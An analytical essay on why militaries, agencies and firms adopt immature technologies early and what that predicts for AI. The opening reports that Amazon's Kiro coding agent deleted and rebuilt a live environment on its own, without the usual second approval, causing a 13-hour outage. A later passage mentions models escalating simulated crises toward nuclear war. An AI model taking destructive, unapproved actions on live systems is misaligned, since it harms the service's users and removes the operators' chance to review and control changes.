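In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud-computing division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent, change a live system. According to employees, Kiro chose to fix a problem by deleting the environment it was working in and rebuilding it. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such a change, but Kiro had the permissions of the engineer using it, and nobody had to approve its changes.

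Amazon disputed the account, blaming an engineer whose permissions were broader than intended. It said the same mistake could happen with any tool and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in part of mainland China. The two accounts are compatible, since the permissions were wrong and an agent that acts on them quickly leaves people less time to notice. Amazon later required a colleague's review before changes to live systems.

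Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked who did. In March its managers discussed a series of failures on its shopping site. Amazon said only one involved AI. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon could find the cause within days because it owned the systems, kept logs and lost sales when they failed.

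### What controlled trials found

Failures that make the news are weak evidence of how AI performs on an ordinary day. Trials that compare people working with and without it are better.

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells a program called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer completes, corrects and signs it. Axon advertised that police in one Colorado city had cut their writing time by 82%. Ian Adams and colleagues tested the program in a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and published the results in 2024. Across 755 reports by 85 officers, those written with AI took about as long as the others. A comparison of more than 6,000 reports over a year had the same result. Correcting a draft may simply take as long as writing one. The trial did not measure accuracy, so the reports written with AI may have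 been better or worse than the others.

Trials in offices and software companies produced a wider range of results.

| Study | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers at 66 firms, 2025 | 7,137 | Users spent two fewer hours a week on email |
| Developers at three companies, 2022–2024 | 4,867 | 26% more tasks completed |
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | 16 | Tasks took 19% longer |

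Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, some of whom worked for Microsoft, ran the office trial, which gave a randomly chosen group access to Microsoft's Copilot. They found that people with access spent less time on email but did the same amount and kind of work, so it is unclear what the saved time was worth to the firms.

The 26% gain for software developers, from a study by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. In a separate study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour once they had an AI assistant, and the newest agents gained most. The company introduced the assistant in stages instead of at random, but the agents' results were easy to count and the agents could ignore its suggestions.

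METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a trial in which 16 open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may be unreliable evidence of productivity gains. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licenses over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

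METR's result was soon out of date. In a later trial with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, though the estimate ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this understated the gain, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. All these trials tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the size of today's gains. The problem with asking users to estimate their own savings, however, does not depend on the model.

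### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In July 2025 MIT's NANDA project published *The GenAI Divide*, which reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. News outlets turned this into the claim that 95% of corporate pilots fail.

The project interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. This was not a random sample of firms. If the 5% that succeeded is a share of the 52 organizations, about three of them succeeded.

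Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The report's figures give different failure rates depending on the kind of tool and the starting point.

| Share of organizations that | General chatbots | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into it | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% |

The 95% failure rate for specialized tools includes organizations that never ran a pilot. Only 20% of organizations piloted such a tool and 5% succeeded with one, so the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 75%. For general chatbots, four in five pilots succeeded.

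The report also could not show why pilots failed or what would have happened without them, because it had no comparison group. It looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which is soon for a tool that requires people to change how they work. An improvement in customer service might not show up in profits. The report concluded that tools failed mainly because they did not remember or learn. NANDA was developing technology for AI agents that do both, so the project had an interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it wrong.

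Even if 75% of pilots really did fail, that would not be a reason to stop running them, because a company that drops a pilot after three months has avoided a bad purchase at little cost.

### Mandates and employees' own choices

*The GenAI Divide* reports that only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but at more than 90% of them employees regularly used personal AI tools for work. An employee who pays for a tool and keeps using it probably benefits from it or believes so, though METR's study of developers shows that this belief can be wrong.

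On December 9, 2025, Pentagon staff logged in to find a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". Some wondered whether their computers had been hacked, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start using the GenAI.mil portal in their daily work immediately, but there was no formal training.

The staff who spoke to DefenseScoop disagreed about the portal. An infantry corporal used it to write procedures for a whole company and said it had covered points the corporal had not thought of. The training plans it wrote for a reservist lacked the proper military terms. An Air Force leader refused to use it until someone explained what it was for. One official objected that the system drew on stored web pages by default and that most users would not know how to turn this off.

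An order can get a useful tool to people who would never have tried it. The corporal had used only commercial chatbots, and the portal gave troops a version that could handle some sensitive information, an advantage over employees pasting the same material into a public website. But when people are ordered to use a tool, usage is a poor guide to whether they find it worthwhile. Rogelberg cites a survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which more than half of workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools and done the job by hand.

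The West Midlands case exposed a different weakness in voluntary use. When employees choose their own tools, managers may not know which documents contain a chatbot's work, so they cannot decide which to check. Training helps with both problems but has not kept pace with use. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for the Pentagon's courses on generative AI, about one for every 30 users of the portal, and there was a waiting list.

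## Which incentives explain early adoption

The table compares the main cases, including successes. Four have not come up earlier: GPS; JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground; the Predator drone; and the Pentomic division, a formation the US Army designed in the 1950s for nuclear war. "Need" means that existing methods were visibly failing. The fourth column covers cost-shifting.

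| Case | Main reasons for adopting | Testing before wide use | Who bore most of the errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convoys, 1943 | Need | Comparison of combat records | Merchant crews | Lasted |
| XCON, 1980 | Need | Experts checked 50 orders | The company | Lasted |
| DART, 1991 | Need | Short trials with planners | US forces | Lasted |
| GPS, in war from 1991 | Need | Satellite and receiver trials | US forces | Lasted |
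| JSTARS, in war from 1991 | Need | Development flights | US forces | Lasted |
| Predator, in war from 1995 | Need | Demonstrations | US forces, later also people near its targets | Lasted |
| Blue Force Tracker, 2003 | Need | Little | US forces | Lasted |
| SAGE, 1958 | Need, rivalry, resources, vendors | Trial network | Taxpayers | Did badly in exercises but ran into the 1980s |
| Body counts, 1965 | Careers, legitimacy | None | Vietnamese villagers | Commanders later disowned them |
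| Computer-scored hamlets, 1970 | Need, legitimacy | Study of an earlier version | Vietnamese villagers | Guided bombing that strengthened the insurgents |
| Pentomic divisions, 1956 | Resources, rivalry | Exercises on parts of the idea | The Army | Army dropped them after about six years |
| Commercial expert systems, 1980s | Rivalry, vendors | Varied | The buyers | About a third lasted |
| Mammography CAD, about 2002 | Resources | Studies without a fair comparison | Women with false alarms, and Medicare | No clear gain in cancers found |
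| Future Combat Systems, 2003 | Need, resources, careers, legitimacy, vendors | Components only | Taxpayers | Pentagon canceled it in 2009 |
| PredPol, 2012 | Resources, vendors | The founders' own trials | Residents and patrol officers | Company closed in 2023 |
| MiDAS, 2013 | Resources | No published test | Benefit claimants | State ended automated decisions in 2015 |
| Robodebt, 2016 | Resources | Pilots without a proper evaluation | Benefit recipients | Government stopped relying on averaging in 2019 |
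| Epic sepsis model, 2018 | Vendors, legitimacy | The vendor's own tests | Patients and staff | Vendor released a better version |
| Maven Smart System, 2020s | Rivalry, resources | Exercises with its developers | People near its targets | In use, with no public count of mistaken strikes |
| VA contract tool, 2025 | Resources | None | VA and its patients | Flagged essential services |

Need was an incentive in all seven cases at the top, where the technology lasted because it helped, and in three of the other 13. Among those 13, the resource incentive appears in nine, vendors in five, rivalry and legitimacy in four each, and careers in two. These counts are rough, because people who know that a technology succeeded are more likely to conclude that it met a real need.

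### When commitments outrun means

Kendrick Kuo's dissertation *Military Magic* develops the resource explanation furthest. Kuo argues that innovation can weaken armed forces when their commitments grow while their money and manpower shrink, whereas most research on military innovation assumes that it makes them stronger. Under that pressure, senior officers gamble on a radically new method that they hope will do more with less, and they fund it by cutting older methods before they know whether the new one works. In war the new method turns out not to be enough, and the troops have to relearn the old ones.

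Kuo's cases include British and German tank forces. Between the world wars, the British army had an empire to guard and a shrinking budget. It built armored formations almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry and artillery, while the German army added tanks to a mixed force. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British tanks repeatedly charged hidden anti-tank guns that artillery could have suppressed. The British did better after they went back to combining infantry, artillery and tanks, and they won at El Alamein in the autumn of 1942. By then they also had about twice as many tanks as their opponents, so the return to older methods was only part of the reason they won.

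The Pentomic division is another of Kuo's cases. President Eisenhower's defense policy relied on nuclear weapons that the Air Force and Navy would deliver. *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020) reports that by 1957 the Army received 22% of the defense budget, less than half the Air Force's share. The Army still expected to fight on the ground, so it designed a division that could use small nuclear weapons and scatter to survive the enemy's. The new infantry division had five battle groups of five companies each instead of the usual three regiments, and 14,000 soldiers instead of about 17,700. The Army announced the change in October 1956, and Time's *The Pentomic Division* reported that it would convert 18 divisions within two years.

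The Army's tests did not show that such a division could win a battle. At a Nevada test site in 1955, the Army placed an armored force 3,000 meters from a nuclear explosion and found that the soldiers could open fire within 30 seconds. Other exercises suggested that better radios would let one commander control five battle groups. In practice, division commanders had to direct 16 units, and their radios were inadequate. The battle groups were also too small to fight for long, according to *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025).

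*A Tale of Two Armies*, a dissertation on the Pentomic division, reports that most accounts give one of two explanations for the Army's reorganization. Either the Army tried and failed to find a way to fight a nuclear war, or it reorganized to win money and prestige in its rivalry with the other services. Both are probably partly true. Fear of nuclear weapons explains the scattered design, while the loss of money and standing better explains why the Army converted nearly every division before it knew whether the design worked.

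The Army handled the replacement differently. It trained and evaluated two new divisions in 1962, converted the rest in 1963 and 1964, and kept the new structure until 1983. Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble* (2026), finds the same pattern in eight military innovations. Those that lasted came from organizations that tested an idea rigorously before spreading it and controlled all the parts that had to change together, such as tactics, equipment and organization. These two abilities matched the outcome in all eight cases, but the perfect match is less impressive because a historian judging how well an army tested an idea already knows what became of it. The Army's two reorganizations also cannot show whether testing or money mattered more, since its budget and manpower both rose between 1961 and 1963.

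Kuo's condition fits several of the civilian cases. Michigan's unemployment agency had more claims and a large debt when it bought MiDAS, and police chiefs turned to forecasting during a recession. The condition does not fit SAGE or the Vietnam metrics, which the United States adopted while military spending was rising. It did hold for the British navy in 1942, which had more ships to protect than its escorts and aircraft could cover, and the navy found a good solution. A shortage therefore makes organizations look for something new, but it doesn't determine whether they choose well.

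What institutions give up to adopt a new method may matter more. The navy gave up nothing when it merged convoys, and DEC kept a technical editor to check XCON's diagrams. But the Army proposed postponing tank upgrades to pay for Future Combat Systems, and Australia's welfare agency stopped asking employers about pay before raising a debt against a recipient.

### Optimism and rivalry

Lin attributes unrealistic forecasts about military technology to psychology, culture and organization. One psychological cause is motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about news they like and "Must I believe this?" about news they don't. Another is the habit of judging only from the evidence at hand. For example, a briefing on a missile interceptor shows the tests in which it hit, and the audience forgets that nobody has tried it against decoys. Programs rarely start without some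 good early result, so people who settle on a first impression tend to settle on a favorable one.

Culture also encourages early adoption. Lin points to the military's can-do attitude and the widespread belief that radar and the atomic bomb won the Second World War. In the 1980s Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger called a shield against Soviet missiles "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on the program, which led to no deployed defensive weapons.

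The organizational causes are harder to describe as optimism. A program that loses its budget early cannot prove itself, so its manager has a reason to sound confident whatever they privately think. Lin calls this strategic misrepresentation and points out that outsiders usually cannot tell it from sincere belief. But officials sometimes left a record of what they knew. Army officials acknowledged that Future Combat Systems was not ready when they started it, and Australian officials knew in 2015 that income averaging might need a new law. Optimism cannot have been the main reason for early adoption in either case.

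It also explains spending on research better than it explains early use. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Officers and contractors called it revolutionary. But the barrel wore out quickly, ships could not supply enough power, and the Navy canceled the gun in 2021 without fielding it. Anyone could see that the barrel was worn, but nobody could see that a hamlet score was sending bombers to the wrong places, and the scores stayed in use.

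Adopting early to beat a rival also takes a kind of optimism, because the risk is worth taking only if the lead lasts. Lin gives the example of missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. In 1971 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird called them the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

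Institutions readily adopt immature tools even without rivals. Government agencies in Michigan and Australia had no competitors, yet they began making automated accusations with less testing than the Air Force gave SAGE or the Army gave its Pentomic divisions. If rivalry were the main cause of early adoption, these agencies should have been more careful than the military. Rivalry does make governments spend more and hurry, as they did after the first Soviet atomic bomb.

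### Imitation and reputation

Organizations may also copy one another. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organizations in the same field become alike. A government or a powerful customer may require a practice, as when Medicare made hospitals report on their sepsis care. Managers who are unsure what works may copy an organization that seems successful, as the Pentagon and the police both copied Wal-Mart. And professionals who share training, consultants and conferences may come to see the same practice as normal.

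Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a test of this idea the same year. They studied American cities that began hiring staff by examination instead of political favor between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted the reform quickly where state law required it. Elsewhere, the first adopters tended to be the cities with the most obvious use for it, judging by features such as size and number of immigrants. These features mattered much less among later adopters, which suggests that cities had begun to adopt the reform because it was expected of a proper city.

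On this evidence, imitation should explain the first adopters poorly and the later ones well. It still has a large role in early adoption, because a tool can remain immature long after the first customer buys it. Dozens of police departments bought PredPol before any independent trial of it, so even the fiftieth customer was adopting an immature tool. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* finds that bandwagons are likely when the gains from an innovation are hard to quantify, as they are for most decision technologies.

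Institutions and their leaders can benefit from copying a popular tool even when it doesn't improve performance. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What bandwagons bring*, studied large American companies that the press associated with popular management methods, such as teams and total quality management, a program for reducing defects throughout a firm. These companies did not perform better financially, but they were more admired, had a reputation for better management and paid their chief executives more.

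*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of information technology at 109 large companies that found a similar effect. Companies named more often in articles mentioning a fashionable technology had higher reputation scores the following year. Because reputation was measured a year later, it is less likely to have caused the press coverage, although good management might explain both. The study also found that companies that invested in fashionable technology did worse at first and better in the long run. So following a fashion can be worthwhile, and the managers who do so benefit before the company does.

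Abrahamson (1996) cautions against treating such fashions as pure conformity. Managers also follow them to close a real gap in performance, and a popular method is often the only one they have heard of. The police chiefs of 2009 fit this description fairly well.

### How much evidence matters

If managers cared mostly about results, a trial in their own organization should settle whether they adopt a change. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what 30 American cities did after 73 randomized trials. The cities had worked with a "nudge unit", a team that rewrites letters and messages so that more people respond, for example by paying a bill. Conditions for adoption were unusually good, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them and the evidence came from the city's own residents. On average, the new messages raised the response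 rate from 15% to about 17%.

The cities adopted the tested message in 27% of cases. Collins's *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* reports that they adopted 25% of messages that had done worse than the alternative, 25% of those that had done better by a margin that could be chance, and 30% of those that had clearly done better. The rate rose with effect size, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials that difference could also be chance.

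Whether the message already existed mattered far more. Cities kept the change in about two-thirds of trials that altered a letter they already sent, but in only about one in eight that introduced a new letter. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra, so printing and mailing costs don't seem to explain the gap. They conclude that the main cause was inertia. A city resends a changed letter the next year by default, but someone has to remember to send a new one.

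The finding comes from small changes to letters, so it may not apply to a $47 million computer system. But it helps explain why slow-moving organizations adopt unproven tools. People rarely resist a tool that fits an existing routine, whatever the evidence for it. Epic's sepsis model and CAD both fitted into work that hospitals and clinics already did. The same inertia then keeps a weak tool in place, which may be why many hospitals kept the first sepsis model after a better one came out.

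### When the office does not pay for its mistakes

An invented example shows how reputation and cost-shifting work together. A new tool has a 0.3 chance of working, for a gain of 10, and a 0.7 chance of failing, for a loss of 10. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so nobody who counted all the losses would adopt it untested.

The deciding office gains 2 from being seen to adopt the tool and gets credit for any benefit, but bears only a fifth of any loss. Its expected value from adopting is 2 + 3 − 1.4 = +3.6. The table shows what happens when either advantage is missing.

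| Reward for being seen to adopt | Share of the loss the office bears | Expected value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | −4 |
| 2 | All | −2 |
| 0 | A fifth | +1.6 |
| 2 | A fifth | +3.6 |

With these numbers, cost-shifting is enough to make the office adopt a bad tool, but the reward for appearing modern is not. That reward would have to exceed 4 to outweigh the full loss.

The example also shows why such an office may not want a test. Suppose someone offers a free trial that will reveal with certainty whether the tool works. For everyone together, the trial raises the expected value from −4 to +3, because they can avoid adopting a tool that doesn't work. The office would have a three-in-ten chance of collecting 12 (the gain plus its reward), for an expected value of 3.6, the same as without the trial. If the trial has any downside for the office, even a month's delay, the office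 does better to skip it.

Publicity can strengthen the incentive to test first. If a failure also reduced the office's payoff by 3 through lost reputation, adopting without a test would be worth only 1.5, and the office would gain up to 2.1 by testing first. This incentive works only if people find out about the failure while the officials responsible are still in their posts and can be blamed. Newspapers reported Robodebt's errors within months, but the public did not learn for years what officials had known about the law.

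The actual cases mostly fit. DEC paid for XCON's mistakes and went looking for them, while the agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt passed the cost of those systems' mistakes on to people on benefits. Future Combat Systems seems to fit too. A failure in battle would have killed American soldiers, but the officers and contractors who made the decision would not have been riding in the vehicles, and most of them would have moved on before a brigade went to war.

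### Early adoption that worked

Three of the successes were used in war before they had passed the usual tests. In January 1991 the Air Force and Army sent two JSTARS prototypes to Saudi Arabia, years before the aircraft was due to enter service. Their radar could track moving vehicles at night and through cloud, and in 49 missions the crews directed strike aircraft to Iraqi columns. GAO still objected in 1997 that the Pentagon had approved full production too soon.

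The Predator drone flew over Bosnia in 1995, a year after its first flight. In 2001 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reported that it was neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it did poorly in bad weather and could not locate targets precisely enough. The Air Force sent it to Afghanistan that autumn, armed with missiles. Commanders compared it with what they already had rather than with the official requirements the testers had used, and nothing else could send them live video for most of a day without risking a pilot.

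Doubts about GPS lasted longer. Skeptics in the 1970s questioned whether it was feasible, and Lin recalls that in 1977 GAO criticized the plan because its intended users had not formally established that they needed it. When the 1991 war against Iraq began, portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were awkward to use, but they were valuable in a desert with few landmarks. Nearly every American vehicle and aircraft now depends on GPS.

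All three were immature by any formal standard, as Future Combat Systems was. But their users could see mistakes quickly and had a reason to care about them. A pilot whom JSTARS sent to a column of trucks could see whether the trucks were there, and a soldier with a bad GPS position could notice that it didn't match the road. The services also began with a few sets and kept their maps and scout aircraft, so a failure would have done little harm. The Army, by contrast, reorganized nearly all its divisions around the Pentomic idea at once.

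Early use taught people something when those who could change or drop the tool both noticed its mistakes and suffered from them. Keeping the old method is not enough by itself. Radiologists who used CAD still read every mammogram, but the software failed because nobody could tell at the time which of its marks were right. Welfare claimants saw errors at once but had no power to stop the system. Where such feedback is impossible, as with a doctrine for nuclear war, the only substitute is a realistic trial before adoption.

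Users can sometimes check one part of a machine's performance but not another. Predator drone crews could judge at once whether the video was clear, but they could not always tell whether the people in it were militants, even after a strike.

### When waiting was the mistake

Skeptics have also been wrong. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review* describes constant doubt about new military technology, from the machine gun to the drone. Lin cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. GPS was underestimated. In 1979 the Pentagon cut the GPS budget and reduced the planned number of satellites from 24 to 18, and the full network was not operating until 1995. Plummer argues that bureaucratic slowness has protected the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm, which is a fair account of the Pentomic divisions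 but does not fit GPS well.

Delay did the most harm where the evidence already existed. German submarines began attacking ships off the American east coast in January 1942. Britain had used convoys since 1939, and its losses showed that merchant ships were safer in convoy than alone. But the US Navy was short of escorts, and its commander, Admiral Ernest King, thought a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none. The Navy did not start regular coastal convoys until May, by which time submarines had sunk hundreds of ships in American waters. Losses along the east coast then fell sharply, and the submarines moved south to the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean, where ships were still sailing alone.

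## What the record predicts for AI

The incentives behind the earlier cases still exist, so similar patterns should appear as institutions adopt AI. The table lists five predictions, each with the cases behind it and a sign outsiders can look for.

| Prediction | Earlier cases | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations will evaluate AI after fielding it and lean on vendors' tests | SAGE, PredPol, the Epic sepsis model | Systems in use with no independent result |
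| They will report usage in place of results | Body counts, PredPol's patrol times | Counts of users or targets without error rates |
| Errors will fall on people who cannot refuse the system | MiDAS, Robodebt | No working appeal for those affected |
| Narrow tasks with quick feedback will succeed before open-ended judgment | XCON and DART, compared with the Pilot's Associate | Lasting uses in which staff soon learn that an answer was wrong |
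| Institutions will drop failed tools quietly and revive them under new names | PredPol, body counts | Retirements without published reasons, and new labels for old functions |

Most of the detailed histories are of failures. Anyone making these predictions in late 2026 also already knows much of the recent evidence. That evidence can contradict the predictions, but a proper test will require evidence from later years.

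### Evaluation after fielding

Federal rules now require testing before deployment, but agencies haven't reported testing for most of their high-impact AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that civilian agencies had until April 3, 2026, to test these uses and add other safeguards, or stop using them. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported finished pre-deployment testing for 45 of them and testing under way for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

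The lack of a reported test does not prove that nobody ran one. The deadline did have some effect, since the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) separately filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

The Pentagon's independent test office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut in 2025, has regained some staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025. But the office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly because some programs had ended or merged. In February 2026, the office covered only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast track to fielding, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding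 weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's staff told GAO some of them now oversee weapons outside their expertise, which raises the risk of troops receiving equipment with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

Some buyers do test first. GAO found that the General Services Administration was testing competing chatbots for reliability before signing multi-year contracts, and that Maven's managers gave several vendors small trial contracts before committing to larger ones. Other agencies lacked the staff for this. VA officials buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims said they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise.

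### Usage in place of results

The Pentagon's counts of chatbot users and targets struck, published without error rates, fit this prediction closely. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes an older example from his own unit. The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014. The drones launched slowly and could not fly in wind and rain that the helicopters could handle, and units started leaving them behind on combat deployments. The Army still named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was publishing papers praising the idea as late as 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program.

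The General Services Administration is an exception. Its officials wanted to pay for chatbots by use instead of by license because they expected most employees to use them little. An agency that pays this way has a reason to ask what each extra prompt is worth. Britain's business department is another exception because its evaluation of Copilot went beyond the time savings employees reported.

### Errors and the people who cannot refuse

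Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. People they stop cannot choose another method. The department had not published an updated inventory when FedScoop checked after the April deadline. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about how to appeal.

The definition of "high-impact" also leaves a gap, because it covers AI whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact did not meet that definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether a tool that informs a human decision is the principal basis for that decision. The program that flagged VA contracts for cancellation might have fallen outside the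 rule because employees were supposed to decide.

The prediction fits office chatbots less well, because their errors can also harm the organization that uses them. Amazon lost service when its coding agent deleted a live system, and the chief constable of West Midlands Police lost his job after a chatbot invented a soccer match. The prediction holds best for policing, benefits and targeting, where the people affected are outside the organization.

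### Narrow tasks and quick feedback

Steckler finds that the US military's AI is still mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. Crews learn within minutes whether a drone arrived. Fully autonomous drones, which would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, are not yet in wide use, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 human pilots in 2025.

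General-purpose AI has done better at broad tasks than the record suggests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions about world events. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

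Forecasting and persuasion are not narrow tasks, but their results can be scored, because events show whether a forecast was right and donors either give or don't. The part of the prediction about feedback therefore looks sounder than the part about narrowness. Deciding whether a building is a lawful target also requires judgment, but it may be months before anyone learns the right answer.

### Quiet retirements and new names

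About 9% of the AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory had ended. The inventory makes these retirements public, an improvement on the 35 years of secrecy around the Sky Shield results. But some agencies do not keep the required ID for each use, so outsiders cannot track a tool if its name or description changes. VA also recorded no lessons when it retired its suicide-prevention program.

Relabeling is common, but there is no clear evidence yet that failed generative AI tools are returning under new names. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. That may have been correct, since office assistants are rarely used to make important decisions. The clearest revivals so far involve predictive policing, and most generative AI tools are too new to have failed and come back.

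### How fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to change slowly. They call AI a "normal technology", by which they mean that it will spread as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, put its transformative effects decades away. In their account, AI has to pass through four stages:

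1. Researchers improve what models can do.
2. Companies turn those abilities into products.
3. Individuals learn to use the products.
4. Organizations, laws and working practices change to suit them.

Better models speed up the first stage but do little to speed up the last. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that access is a poor measure of use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Narayanan's talk also cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

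Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the military. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, builds on it in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), arguing that three conditions weaken or reverse the pressures that usually slow adoption. Fear of an adversary gives militaries a reason to adopt technology before the evidence is in, taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield bear most of the consequences of mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding those mistakes. He notes that no private firm faces anything like the Pentagon's order to review the funding of exercises that leave AI out.

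Sullivan's contrast with civilian life is too sharp. Most American mammography clinics adopted computer-aided detection without good evidence that it helped, which doesn't fit his picture of medicine as a field of cautious practitioners. VA already uses machine learning to help assess claims, though he writes that no government seems eager to let AI distribute benefits. Michigan and Australia automated accusations against claimants with much simpler software. Some peacetime offices also shift costs onto others and face weak outside checks.

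The military is not always fast, either. Steckler points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. The Pentagon's Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous drones within two years but had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. In 2024, the captain of a warship fighting Houthi forces off Yemen put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.

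The two views fit together better when fielding AI is treated separately from learning to use it. A headquarters can start using Maven as soon as it is ordered to, but thousands of units cannot learn new ways of fighting that quickly. Sullivan's conditions mainly speed up fielding, while the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow down learning. An institution that adopts AI early can therefore make mistakes with it well before it benefits.

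Their forecasts about what AI can do have held up less well than their account of institutions. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The tie in forecasting is still consistent with the first prediction, though the professionals have lost nearly all of their lead since spring 2025. The donation result is evidence against the second, at least if giving money to a stranger's cause is against one's interest.

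### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers spent about a decade building SAGE for one job, whereas an AI model may do thousands of jobs and may have a successor within months. Evidence about AI therefore goes out of date quickly, as METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers soon did. A poor result is weak evidence about next year's model, and a good result may not hold after a vendor's update.

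Testing an AI system on one task also reveals little about how it will perform on another, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not exist. Results depend on the model's instructions as well. Several studies found that off-the-shelf language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. Panter, in *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, reports an experiment in which telling a model to be cautious significantly reduced escalation. Neither result describes the system an agency would field.

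Millions of employees can now try a model at once. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that high prices and slow connections gave early internet users time to learn, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone immediately. For low-stakes work, this quick, wide access is an advantage that SAGE's designers never had, because a clerk can find out in an afternoon which tasks a chatbot does badly. It helps much less when wrong answers are hard to tell from right ones.

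SAGE lost track of bombers, and most of the boxes PredPol flagged contained no crime. A capable AI system's failures are more likely to come from people trusting it too much. In a hypothetical example, a weak system gets 10% of cases wrong, and staff who expect mistakes catch nine in ten of them. A strong system gets 2% wrong, but staff rarely find a mistake, so they stop looking hard and catch only a quarter. If the organization then gives the strong system five times as much work, it ends up with 7.5 times as many uncaught errors.

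| | Weak system | Strong system | Strong system, more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| System's errors | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors staff catch | 90 | 5 | 25 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 15 | 75 |

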